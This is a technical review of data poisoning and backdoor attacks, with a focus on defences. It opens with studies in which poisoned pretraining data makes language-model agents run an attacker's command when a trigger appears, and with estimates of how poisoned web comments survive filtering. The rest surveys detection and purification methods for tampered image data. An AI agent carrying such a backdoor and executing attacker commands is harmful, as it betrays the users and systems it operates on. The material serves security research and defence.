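In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor with a more dangerous effect than gibberish. It was meant to make an AI agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They trained language models on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. Poisoned documents, again added to the collection, made up 0.1% of the first stage of training, and all later stages used clean data.

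They tested two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was an ordinary-looking file path, which could already exist on the victim's computer. The table shows how often the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

| Parameters | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
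| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tasks. Clean training in the later stages didn't remove the backdoor. A single try would succeed less often than the table suggests.

These results don't confirm that 250 documents are enough for any behaviour. The 0.1% amounts to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the rare string triggered the command in 1.4% of cases in a single training run. All three models also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment shows that larger models learned this backdoor better, but it doesn't show what happens when the amount of clean text also grows.

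### Would poisoned text reach the training set?

Adding documents to a collection by hand skips the heavy filtering that developers apply to web text before training on it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text would get through this filtering if an attacker posted it as comments on other people's web pages. For a developer who counts pages, such a comment is an in-place alteration, because the page is still one record, with about 38 extra words.

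They simulated the comments in stored copies of real pages and multiplied three probabilities:

- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the inserted comments were still there after a program had extracted the text.
- 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality.

The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the training set would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages. The same analysis found that text in online advertisements would almost never get through, because it doesn't appear in the part of the page that the extraction program reads.

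However, the 250 figure comes from Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents, while the 0.13% figure is for short, natural-sounding questions and answers. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the harmful effect of unnatural text but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. A particular attack could therefore need quite a different number of pages.

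They also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models came to share the preference. Later training on clean conversations removed more of it from larger models. The smallest kept about 40% of the effect, while a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for a command tied to a trigger. The difference may arise because ordinary conversations rarely contain the trigger, so training on them has little chance to correct the command, whereas a general preference doesn't depend on a trigger. Neither paper tests this explanation.

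### How overall quality falls with the share of poison

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied the general loss of quality instead of backdoors in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*. They trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the text was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase followed

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where ε is the poison fraction. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

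That is surprising because theory predicts a = 2 if the training loss depends smoothly on ε. A small amount of poison then shifts the model's parameters in proportion to ε. The model starts at the minimum of its clean loss, where the slope is zero, so that loss rises with the square of the shift. Cutting the poison to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth.

Halder and colleagues get other exponents from data in which rare examples have very large values. Suppose the chance that a value exceeds t is t^(−q), and training clips all values at a limit τ. Clipping discards some of the clean information, which causes an error proportional to τ^(−(q−1)). A higher limit reduces this error but gives the poison more influence, in proportion to ετ. The two effects balance when

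τ^(−(q−1)) = ετ, so τ = ε^(−1/q).

The error is then ε^((q−1)/q), and the loss rises with its square, ε^(2−2/q). This holds if the model has far more training examples than parameters. If the number of parameters grows in step with the number of examples, the exponent is q/(q+2). The table compares the three cases for q = 4.

| Case | Exponent | Effect of cutting the poison to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
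| Smooth loss | 2 | damage falls by a factor of 100 |
| Rare large values, ample data | 1.5 | damage falls by a factor of 32 |
| Rare large values, parameters in step with data | 0.67 | damage falls by a factor of 4.6 |

In the last case, removing most of the poison helps much less than a developer might expect. Halder and colleagues proved these results for a simplified linear model and present the link to real language models as a hypothesis. The experiments added corrupted text to the training data, whereas in the theory poisoned examples replace clean ones. The results are compatible with the finding about 250 documents, because that finding concerns whether a backdoor works, and so few documents would hardly affect average quality.

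### Few confirmed incidents

All the harm described so far comes from demonstrations. Confirmed attacks on real data are much rarer, and in the best-documented recent ones, people added false content rather than secretly altering existing records.

AdNews (2026), in *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems*, reported that a Reddit group with 46,000 followers was encouraging people to post false stories for AI companies to collect. Similar groups once got the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to include the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But AI search summaries often draw on pages that the search engine has just found, so the mistake doesn't show that a model had learned the claim in training.

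*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes how poisoned data sets and poisoned copies of models can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands. The paper examines what an attacker could do and does not report a known break-in.

Artists who use Glaze and Nightshade do alter real images slightly, but the pictures are their own.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already exploited lapsed domains. In CC-3M, they examined every domain that hosted more than ten of the images and found one that had a new owner and returned different pictures. The owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about 175 million images had changed within months of the release, so they could check only a few thousand of the 4.1 million domains involved, and they found none that looked malicious.

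That search could easily have missed a faint mark. For CC-3M, the researchers had the original files and could detect a change of a single byte. For LAION-400M, they had only a numerical summary of each original image's content and counted an image as changed if its summary differed by more than a small amount, so an image with one altered pixel would probably have counted as unchanged.

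## Can the alteration be found?

A one-pixel alteration is easy to find for anyone who has a trustworthy earlier copy of the files, or who suspects that kind of change and tests for it. Everyone else has to look for odd statistics in the data or odd behaviour in a model trained on them, and both methods miss some attacks.

### Looking at the images

Reviewers look at images one at a time, and a single altered pixel rarely seems suspicious because faulty camera pixels and compression also leave specks. A yellow dot in one airplane picture could be such a speck. The only sign of tampering is that the dot is in the same place in every airplane picture. To notice that, a reviewer would have to remember the positions of specks across many pictures. Viewing all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for two seconds each would also take about 28 hours.

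Averaging the images in a class makes a repeated alteration visible. If a developer averages all 5,000 airplane images into one picture, the airplanes blur together and neighbouring pixels end up with almost the same colour. If every image has the same pixel's blue value set to 0, that pixel still averages 0 while the blue values around it average, say, 120, so it appears as a sharp dot. Ten such pictures cover all ten classes. But if only 20 airplane images have the mark, the average at that position falls from 120 to 119.5, which is too small a change to see.

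### Comparing digests

A developer with a trusted earlier copy can compare the files byte by byte. To save space, the developer can instead keep only a digest of each file, a fixed-length checksum computed by a cryptographic hash function. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest. It splits the file into 64-byte blocks and mixes each one into a running value through 64 rounds of additions, shifts and logical operations. A changed bit affects more of the running value with each round, until about half of its bits differ. The running value carries into the next block, so the final digest looks unrelated to the original one. For example, "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit in standard text encoding, but their SHA-256 digests begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3.

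Adding up the bytes would be a poor substitute for a cryptographic digest, because an attacker who lowered one blue value by 200 could raise other values by a total of 200 and leave the sum unchanged. Nobody knows a practical way to make such a compensating change under SHA-256. The older function MD5, which the CIFAR-10 download page uses, is weaker, because someone who prepares two different files can give them the same digest. A dishonest publisher could therefore show reviewers a clean file and send other people an altered one. But an outsider still has no practical way to alter an existing file and keep its MD5 digest.

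One digest for a whole file shows that something changed but not where. Separate SHA-256 digests for each of the 50,000 training images take up 1.6 million bytes in total, about 1% of the size of the images, and identify every altered image.

A matching digest can't reveal tampering that happened before someone computed it, as when a publisher releases images that are already altered. The check also fails if the attacker can overwrite the list of digests along with the images.

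Harmless changes cause false alarms, because resizing a picture or saving it again as a JPEG also changes its digest. Developers who record exactly how they processed their images can repeat the processing on the trusted originals and compare the results, if the software always produces identical output.

Perceptual hashes tolerate such changes because they describe roughly what a picture looks like. A simple one shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 grey squares and records, in 64 bits, whether each square is brighter or darker than the average. It can help find copies of a photograph, but it rarely detects small alterations. In a 32 by 32 image, each square averages 16 pixels. Blue contributes only 11% of the brightness in the usual formula, so changing one pixel's blue value from 200 to 0 darkens the pixel by about 23 steps out of 255 and its square by about 1.4. The hash changes only if the square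 was already within about 1.4 steps of the average.

### What official guidance recommends

*AI Data Security* (2025) recommends that anyone who compiles a data set attach a cryptographic hash to every raw item, and that users discard any download that fails the hash check. The US National Security Agency wrote the guide with two other US agencies and with cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

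They also recommend digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify, so an attacker who replaces both the images and their digests can't produce a valid one. The creator signs the original data, and whoever makes a later change signs the revision. A developer who permanently stores a resized, cropped or flipped image should add it as a new entry and document the change. The developer should also verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the developer should stop the run and audit the whole database.

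These measures are well suited to detecting tampering in storage or in transit, but they can't clean data altered at the source. The agencies ask users to check the data "as much as possible" before signing the data. They admit that subtle edits that look valid to people but affect a model, such as hidden watermarks, are harder to defend against.

Some of their other advice fits small alterations poorly. They suggest that abrupt, dramatic changes in a model's performance point to an attack, while slow changes point to a natural shift in the data, but a backdoor may cause neither kind of change. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. That may not be enough, since Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked almost regardless of how much clean text surrounded them.

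The NIST guide by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) similarly recommends using access controls, cleaning the data and recording its origin. It suggests protecting a data set's integrity after cleaning, which is the right order because signing altered data only preserves the alteration. The guide describes targeted poisoning as "notoriously challenging to defend against".

### Testing the data without an earlier copy

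The alteration that Alberti and colleagues made leaves an obvious statistical trace. In 5,000 ordinary airplane photographs, the blue value at any position varies widely. After the tampering, the blue value at one position is 0 in every photograph, so its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is zero. A developer can compute the variance of each of the 3,072 values in each of the ten classes with a few lines of code. Among the 30,720 results, the only zero is for the class, position and colour that were altered. The same test would find all ten marks of One-Pixel Shortcut, because each class has a fixed colour at a fixed position.

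But the test fails if the attacker marks only part of the class. Suppose the clean blue values at that position have a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 65, and five of the 5,000 images have a 0 there anyway. If the attacker sets the value to 0 in a randomly chosen share m of the images, the variance becomes

(1 − m) × 65² + m(1 − m) × 120².

| Images marked | Mean | Variance | Images with a blue value of 0 |
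|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 4,225 | 5 |
| 20 | 119.5 | 4,265 | 25 |
| 2,500 | 60 | 5,713 | about 2,500 |
| 3,533 | 35 | 4,225 | about 3,530 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

Marking half of the class raises the variance, and marking 71% of it leaves the variance unchanged. Counting zeros works much better. If the count is normally about 5 at every position, chance would almost never produce a count of 25, even among 30,720 counts. With ten marked images the count would be about 15, and roughly seven positions would reach that by chance. In real photographs the counts vary more between positions, because black or overexposed areas make extreme values common in some places. In MNIST, where digits stand on a black background, many pixels near the edge never vary, so a developer also has to compare each class with the others.

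Other alterations leave no repeated value. The checkerboard pattern of Yang and colleagues adds or subtracts 10 steps, so the resulting value depends on the original colour. Twenty marked images out of 5,000 move the class average by 0.04 steps at each position, while random variation between samples of that size moves it by about 0.9. A developer could measure how strongly each image matches a checkerboard, but only after suspecting that pattern. Feature collision and gradient matching are even harder to find this way, because the attacker computes a different alteration for each image.

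More general methods look for records that differ from the rest, so developers can use them without guessing the pattern. NIST notes that they work better when the attacker has altered a relatively large share of the data and are less effective against stealthy attacks. One early method leaves a record out of training if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. That makes sense against an attacker who wants to damage the whole model, but a backdoor record may not lower accuracy.

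Detection also has a theoretical limit. According to research that NIST cites, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. For example, if one camera took all the airplane photographs and its sensor never recorded blue at one position, the files could be identical to tampered ones. A statistical test can find the suspicious value, but only the history of the files can show whether someone put it there. Developers have good reason to remove it either way, because a network would learn the same shortcut.

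### Reconstructing a trigger from the trained model

A developer can also train a model on the suspect data and examine what it has learned. Activation clustering, for example, sorts the images of each class into two groups by their activations, the numbers each image produces inside the network. If the groups separate cleanly, the smaller one probably contains the altered images. This works only if altered and clean images produce different enough activations.

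Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, instead try to reconstruct the trigger. If a network has learned a backdoor, a small change will move nearly all images of some class into the attacker's target class. Between two ordinary classes, a single pattern that works on nearly every image has to be much larger. Their method needs no clean data and works as follows:

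1. Train a network on the suspect data without augmentation, so that it learns any trigger exactly.
2. Choose a source class s and a possible target class t, and start with an empty pattern v.
3. Adjust v in small steps so that adding it to images of class s makes the network answer t, while subtracting it from images labelled t makes the network answer something else.
4. Stop when at least 95% of the images of class s receive the answer t, and record the L2 size of v.
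5. Repeat for every pair of classes, and check whether the pattern for one target class is unusually small.
6. If so, subtract that pattern from every image labelled with the target class, remove those whose answer changes, and train again.

In step 3, the method increases

average of log(1 − p_t(x − v)) over images labelled t + average of log p_t(x + v) over images labelled s

where p_t is the probability that the network gives to class t. The second average rewards a pattern that acts as a trigger. The first rewards one that undoes the trigger in images where the attacker has already put it, which helps the search recover the whole pattern instead of the smallest part that works.

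Step 5 uses a statistical test. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, and the method takes 1 divided by the size of each pattern, so a small pattern gives a large number. For each possible target class, it fits a curve to the 81 numbers that belong to other targets. Let G be the share of that curve below the largest of the nine remaining numbers. The probability of a result at least that extreme is then 1 − G⁹. The method takes the smallest such probability, p, over the ten classes and corrects it for having tried all ten:

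1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

The method reports an attack if the corrected probability is below 0.05. If G is 0.9999, this probability is about 0.009, so the method reports an attack. If G is 0.99, it is about 0.6, so the method treats the pattern as ordinary.

Xiang and colleagues tested six faint triggers on CIFAR-10, including a chessboard pattern that changed pixel values by only 2 on a 255-step scale. For each attack, they altered 500 to 600 training images, gave them the target label and trained two versions of a ResNet. The method detected all 18 attacks on both networks and always identified the right target class. It also raised one false alarm on 12 clean data sets. After Xiang and colleagues removed the suspicious images and retrained, the attack success rate fell from 86–99.9% to at most 4.9%, and accuracy on clean images did not suffer. In the worst case, however, the removal also discarded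 20.9% of the clean images in the target class.

One of the triggers changed a single colour value in each of four pixels. The method recovered only one of the four, which according to Xiang and colleagues was the pixel the network had actually learned. So the method can find a trigger that is effectively a single pixel.

The last step is harder when the altered images have correct labels. If someone marks a few airplanes and leaves them labelled "airplane", the network may still classify them as airplanes after the developer subtracts the pattern. Its answers then don't change, so the images stay in the training set. The search could still reveal the backdoor, because adding the mark to images of frogs would make the network classify them as airplanes. The number of searches is another obstacle, since a model with 1,000 classes has 999,000 ordered pairs of classes. According to NIST, trigger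 reconstruction also generally assumes a fixed pattern, so it has difficulty with triggers that change from image to image.

### Using a few confirmed examples

*SAGE* describes a method for a developer who has already confirmed that some images are altered. Many older methods rely instead on a set of images that experts have checked and believe to be clean, but reviewers can miss alterations. If 1% of a data set has been altered and reviewers miss 86% of the altered images they see, a random set of 100 images that passes their inspection has about a 58% chance of containing at least one altered image. In an earlier test, one such method performed worse than random selection when a single image among 100 was altered.

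The researchers behind *SAGE* first train a network on CIFAR-100 to produce similar lists of numbers for images of the same class. They then choose 22 images from the suspect data, two confirmed clean ones from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and two confirmed altered ones. For every other image, the method computes its similarity to each of the 22, on a scale where 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. The estimated probability that the image has been altered is

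Σ e^(τ × similarity) × g / Σ e^(τ × similarity)

where g is 1 for a confirmed altered image and 0 for a clean one, and τ sets how much the most similar examples count. The method removes the image if the result is at least 0.5.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.8 to each of the two altered examples and 0.6 to each of the 20 clean ones. With τ = 13, the result is 0.57 and the method removes the image, but with τ = 3.5, the result is 0.17 and the image stays. The paper's appendix gives τ as about 13 in one comparison and about 3.5 in another, for what appears to be the same network.

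When 500 images in the CIFAR-10 training set were altered, the method found at least 480 of them on average in tests of feature collision, gradient matching and a related attack. It removed between 769 and 995 images in total. The next table compares it with three other methods on gradient matching with changes of up to 16/255. Deep k-NN removes images whose labels disagree with those of similar images, Meta-Sift removes the 1,000 images it ranks as least trustworthy, and EPIC drops images that remain isolated from the others during training.

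| Method | Altered images found, out of 500 | Images removed | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% | 87.9% |

The number of altered images found strongly favours SAGE, and is better evidence for it than the fall in attack success, which is hard to interpret. Deep k-NN left 461 altered images in the training set, yet attack success still fell from 95% to 10%. Accuracy also fell by almost five points, although Deep k-NN had removed fewer than 0.5% of the images. Both drops suggest that the retraining differed in some way from the original training and weakened the attack by itself.

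Results were weaker for clean-label backdoors, for which the attacker altered 10% of the target class.

| Attack | Success without a defence | Success after SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% |

A competing method reduced success on all four to between 4.5% and 10.2%, but the resulting models classified only about half of the clean images correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found 126 of the 250 altered images.

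The choice of clean examples also matters: when the researchers picked them at random instead of taking two from each class, the method discarded between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images. They regard an attacker who deliberately makes the altered images unlike one another as the most fundamental threat to the method, but they have not tested this case. They also have not tested what happens if an altered image gets into the clean examples by mistake.

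Someone has to find the first two altered images before SAGE can look for the rest. If the mark is a single pixel, a simpler method might then be enough. Comparing the two confirmed images could reveal the pixel they share, and searching for its value would find every other image with the mark.

### Finding the trigger when the model is in use

Many organisations buy access to a model without seeing its training data or parameters, but they can still check the images they send to it for triggers. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents a method called TRIM, which needs only the model's output. A separate program divides the image into regions, and TRIM paints over one region at a time with plausible content. If the output changes, the region may contain a trigger. TRIM then repaints all the suspicious regions in the original image and runs the model on the result.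 It skips regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, because they probably show the main object, and removing that would change an untampered model's output too.

On CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 97.9% to 3.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. On ten classes of ImageNet, the average success rate fell from 78.5% to 5.1% and clean accuracy from 81.6% to 76.8%. One of the five ImageNet attacks succeeded only 10.5% of the time without a defence, which is about chance, so the 78.5% average understates how well the other four worked.

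TRIM also worked against triggers made of several separate parts, reducing the attack success rate from 88.2% to 2.0%. It was less effective against triggers that the attacker computes separately for each image, and 16.3% of those attacks still succeeded. In these tests, TRIM wrongly flagged between 3% and 6% of clean images.

The smallest patch in the experiments was 3 by 3 pixels, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about single-pixel changes. TRIM might miss such a change because it discards very small regions before testing them. At its highest quality, it repaints a region with an image generator, which takes almost six seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for a simpler method that fills the gap from the surrounding pixels.

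Models that describe pictures in words require a different test. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *HalluProbe* that a backdoored model tends to mention the attacker's target word even without the trigger when the picture contains little information. Their test adds noise to 100 clean images, pushes the model to invent details, and counts the words that disappear when the model relies more on the original picture. If "dog" makes up 18% of these words and the next most common word makes up 4%, the score is the difference, 0.14. A score above a set threshold indicates a backdoor.

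The reported accuracy is more than 90% against six attacks on three models. The tester needs access to the model's internal scores and needs a known backdoored model to set the threshold. The test also focuses on attacks that change labels, so it offers little assurance against in-place alterations that leave captions correct.

### Removing one trigger may leave others

A developer who has reconstructed a trigger may try to repair the model by training it to give correct answers when the trigger is present. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that other patterns can still set off the same backdoor. They compare the network's average internal representation of clean images with that of triggered ones, and call the difference the backdoor direction. They search for a change to each image that makes the network give the target answer and moves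 the image's representation in that direction. They allow no colour value to change by more than 32/255.

They tried this on CIFAR-10 networks repaired with one of two published methods, BAN or NAD. After BAN, the original trigger succeeded between 8% and 21% of the time, but the new patterns succeeded between 74% and 87% of the time. After NAD, the ranges were 7% to 10% for the original trigger and 63% to 85% for the new patterns. The new patterns' success rates are lower than the "more than 90%" in the paper's introduction, but they still show that a developer can't judge a repair by testing only the original trigger.

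It is less certain that the new patterns use the backdoor. Abad and colleagues compute a separate change for each image and allow it to be four times as large as the common limit of 8/255. An attacker with that much freedom can often fool an untampered network too, which would be ordinary evasion. In their tests, a standard evasion attack with no guidance from d produced the target answer on 97% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images for three of four backdoored networks, even at 8/255. The main results don't include a test of the guided search on networks that never had a backdoor, which would show how much of its success depends on the poisoning.

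The experiments also concern repairs to a model that has already learned the backdoor. A developer who still has the training data can instead remove the altered images and train a model from scratch, as Xiang and colleagues did. The new model does not inherit the backdoor, but it can still learn the trigger from any altered images that the search missed.

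## Can preprocessing or training make small alterations harmless?

Preprocessing can erase a single altered pixel, and developers can apply it to every image without knowing which ones are altered. But each treatment misses some kinds of alteration, and most treatments make the model less accurate. With some voting methods, developers can prove that changes up to a certain number won't affect the model's answer, but so far that number is small.

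### Median filtering

A median filter replaces each value with the median of its neighbourhood, usually a square of 3 by 3 values. Suppose the nine blue values in the square centred on an altered pixel are 118, 120, 121, 119, 0, 122, 120, 117 and 121. In order of size they are 0, 117, 118, 119, 120, 120, 121, 121 and 122. The median is the fifth value, 120, so the filter replaces the 0 with 120 and removes the mark. Averaging would replace the 0 with about 106, which leaves a weaker mark.

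The developer has to filter the images before training. Networks like those of Alberti and colleagues cannot recognise an airplane without the altered pixel, so filtering images only after training would not repair the networks.

The filter also removes real detail. It rounds off sharp corners and erases lines one pixel wide, because such a line fills only three of the nine pixels in the square. In a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, a ship's mast may be one pixel wide.

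An alteration survives a 3 by 3 median filter if it fills at least five of the nine pixels in the filter's window. A block of 2 by 2 altered pixels fills at most four, so the filter removes it from an even background, but the middle of a 3 by 3 block survives. A small shift in the brightness of the whole image also survives, because the median shifts by the same amount.

The faint checkerboard of Yang and colleagues also survives median filtering, at least where the picture is smooth. If the pattern alternately raises and lowers values of 120 by 10, a three-by-three square centred on a 130 contains five values of 130 and four of 110. The median is 130, so the filter leaves the central value unchanged. The mean is about 121, so averaging removes most of the pattern and works better than the median here, although the median works better against a single altered pixel.

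### Compression

JPEG compression discards fine detail in several steps. It converts the picture into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually halves the width and height of the colour channels. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and describes every block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, from flat to very fine. Finally, it divides each weight by a step size, which is generally larger for finer patterns, and rounds the result to a whole number.

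Lowering one pixel's blue value by 200 lowers its brightness by about 23 and its bluish colour channel by 100. The colour change shrinks to 25 when the program averages four neighbouring pixels. Changing one value shifts each of the 64 weights by at most a quarter of that change, or about 6 in both channels. At a quality setting of 50, common software rounds brightness weights to steps of at least 10 and colour weights to steps of at least 17. Most steps are much larger, so rounding usually removes the shift. The shift may still push a weight to the next step in some photographs but not in others, so the mark is no longer consistent. Changing a black pixel to white can shift the brightness weights by up to 64, so removing that change takes much stronger compression.

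*APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared many such treatments on CIFAR-10 images altered to make them useless for training. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images.

| Treatment of the training images | One-Pixel Shortcut | Error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crops and flips only | 14.69 | 20.78 |
| Gaussian blur | 13.38 | 14.71 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 19.88 | 92.03 |
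| Fewer colour levels | 37.32 | 37.94 |
| Cutout | 52.98 | 18.79 |
| CutMix | 64.72 | 22.28 |
| Reconstruction with a diffusion model | 66.16 | 75.62 |
| Hardest of several random distortions | 77.99 | 93.61 |
| JPEG compression | 78.48 | 80.72 |
| Adversarial training | 14.95 | 82.51 |

JPEG compression worked best against the single-pixel edit, but accuracy was still about 16 points below the 94% that Wu and colleagues reported for a ResNet-18 trained on clean images. The compression itself probably causes part of the gap, because accuracy after compression never exceeded 85.44% for any of the nine alterations compared.

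Blurring didn't help. If an altered pixel has a blue value of 0 and its neighbours have 120, replacing each value with the average of the 3 by 3 square around it lowers nine values by about 13 each. This leaves a faint spot in the same place in every image of the class, which a network can learn just as it learned the pixel. Qin and colleagues did not include a median filter.

Converting images to greyscale removed almost all the harm from error-minimising noise but hardly any from the single-pixel change. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) attributes such differences to how finely a pattern varies. Greyscale removes broad patterns of colour, while JPEG compression removes fine patterns, of which a single altered pixel is an extreme example. These simple treatments restored the accuracy of networks trained on altered CIFAR-10 images to an average of 81.73% across 12 types of alteration.

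Compression may help less with larger images. When Qin and colleagues tested it on 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy reached only 32–41% for three types of alteration. They did not test the one-pixel marks on those classes.

A developer can also protect a trained model against evasion by compressing the images it receives. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that this often restored the right answer when the attacker had changed every value slightly, but failed as the changes grew. *Shield* (2018) reports that stronger compression generally recovered more accuracy under attack but lost more on ordinary images. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes an earlier experiment in which compression at a very low quality setting of 10 reversed at most 30% of successful attacks with changes of 16/255. The experimenters did not check how many ordinary images the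 compression made the model misclassify.

None of these three tests used single-pixel changes. Morshed and colleagues list some defences designed against such changes, including one that cleans only the suspicious patches of an image and succeeded 98.6% of the time on CIFAR-10. The same row of their table lists damage to clean images as this method's limitation and preservation of clean images as its notable result.

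### Cropping, masking and mixing

Random cropping moves the mark but seldom removes it. A common version for CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border and cuts out a 32 by 32 square at random. The mark can land in 81 places, or up to 162 with random flips. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it can detect the mark in any of these places.

Cutout often blanks out a 16-by-16-pixel square, which hides a single-pixel mark 25% of the time if the mark is in the middle of the image but only 6% to 8% of the time if it is in a corner. Even a few images with the mark hidden can help, as the exceptions did in Truong and Truong's experiment with coloured borders.

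CutMix pastes part of one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to their areas. It did better than Cutout against the single-pixel edit, perhaps because it also puts the pixel into images that mostly show something else. If the network trains on an image that contains the airplane pixel but is labeled mostly "frog", it can't rely on the pixel alone.

In Qin and colleagues' experiments, CutMix raised accuracy by 50 points against one-pixel marks, which contradicts their conclusion that ordinary augmentation appears ineffective against all the alterations they tested. CutMix did fail against most of the others, including error-minimising noise, which covers the whole image and so remains visible outside any patch.

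A more compute-intensive method distorts each image in several random ways and trains on the version with the highest loss. A shortcut keeps the loss low, so that version tends to be the one in which the shortcut is most damaged. The method did nearly as well as JPEG compression against single-pixel edits and much better against error-minimising noise.

### Why resisting small changes everywhere may not stop one large change

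Adversarial training left accuracy on the one-pixel data at 14.95%, almost the same as without a defence, because the pixel is changed by far more than the usual limit of 8/255.

In a linear model, small changes across the whole input do the most damage when the sizes of the weights add up to a large total, while one large change needs only a single large weight. Training against small changes therefore keeps the total down but doesn't limit the largest weight. It can even make the model depend on a few highly informative input values, because the model can then perform well with a small total weight. A large change to one of those values can be enough to fool it.

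Training against small changes across the whole image may also have made networks that read handwritten digits easier to fool with a few altered pixels. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, quote earlier tests in which an attack had to change a median of nine pixels to fool an ordinary network, but only four to fool a network trained this way. But the same kind of training made networks for CIFAR-10 harder to fool with five altered pixels, though training against sparse changes worked better.

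### Rebuilding the training images

Purification changes each training image enough to destroy a hidden pattern while keeping the picture recognisable. In one approach, the developer adds noise to the image to drown out the alteration, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures.

Combining treatments can make up for the weaknesses of each. *ECLIPSE* (2024) tested diffusion, greyscale and added noise against eight alterations of CIFAR-10, none of which was a single-pixel edit. Average accuracy was 60.18% with diffusion alone and 83.82% with all three treatments. Adding a treatment can also lower accuracy. Against one alteration, accuracy was 84.07% with diffusion and added noise, but 41.30% with diffusion and greyscale.

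More recent tests cover alterations that protect photographs from unwanted training. In *DP^2-VL* (2026), owners alter private photographs before someone uses them to train a model that interprets pictures and text. JPEG compression removed some of the protection, and diffusion removed more. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examined how compression weakens such alterations, using 50 images of the kind people use to teach an image generator a new object. The changes to the colour values clustered around two peaks before compression, but followed a single bell-shaped curve, much like random errors, after compression at quality 25.

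*Mendata*, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses images that are probably clean as a reference for repairing the rest. It converts every image x into a list of numbers f(x) with a pretrained network, then looks for changes δ to the untrusted images that make the two groups hard to tell apart. In simplified form, it solves

min over δ, max over h of [ average of h(f(x + δ)) over untrusted images − average of h(f(x)) over reference images ]

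where h is a small network that gives each image a score. The scores may not change faster than the lists of numbers do, which makes the largest possible difference between the averages a measure of the distance between the groups. The method works in up to 30 rounds:

1. Train h to give the untrusted images higher scores than the reference images.
2. Select the highest-scoring untrusted images, which are 5% of them on CIFAR-10.
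3. Change each selected image slightly to lower its score, then begin the next round.

At the end, the program doubles all the changes it has made.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on gradient-matching attacks that altered 500 CIFAR-10 training images by up to 16/255. The table shows the results for a backdoor. In the purified cases, the reference set contained 10% or 30% of the clean training images.

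| Training data | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Not purified | 91.93% | 89.47% |
| Clean reference images only (10%) | 56.05% | 6.55% |
| Random noise added, clean reference set (10%) | 90.55% | 35.76% |
| Purified, clean reference set (10%) | 91.30% | 2.76% |
| Purified, reference set 0.9% altered (30%) | 91.94% | 31.94% |

Purification with a clean reference set therefore stopped nearly all the attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. The last row shows what can go wrong when the reference set is hardly cleaner than the full data, with 0.9% of its images altered instead of 1%. This reference set contained about 135 of the 500 altered images, which went into training unchanged because the method repairs only the images outside the reference set.

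In another test, an existing detection method chose 3,000 reference images per class. The attack then succeeded 4.99% of the time, and accuracy was 89.60%. If someone has marked every image of a class, the developer would need to find clean reference images of that class outside the data set. Huang and colleagues didn't test single-pixel marks, which might hardly change the lists of numbers that the method compares.

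### Proving that a few changed pixels can't change the answer

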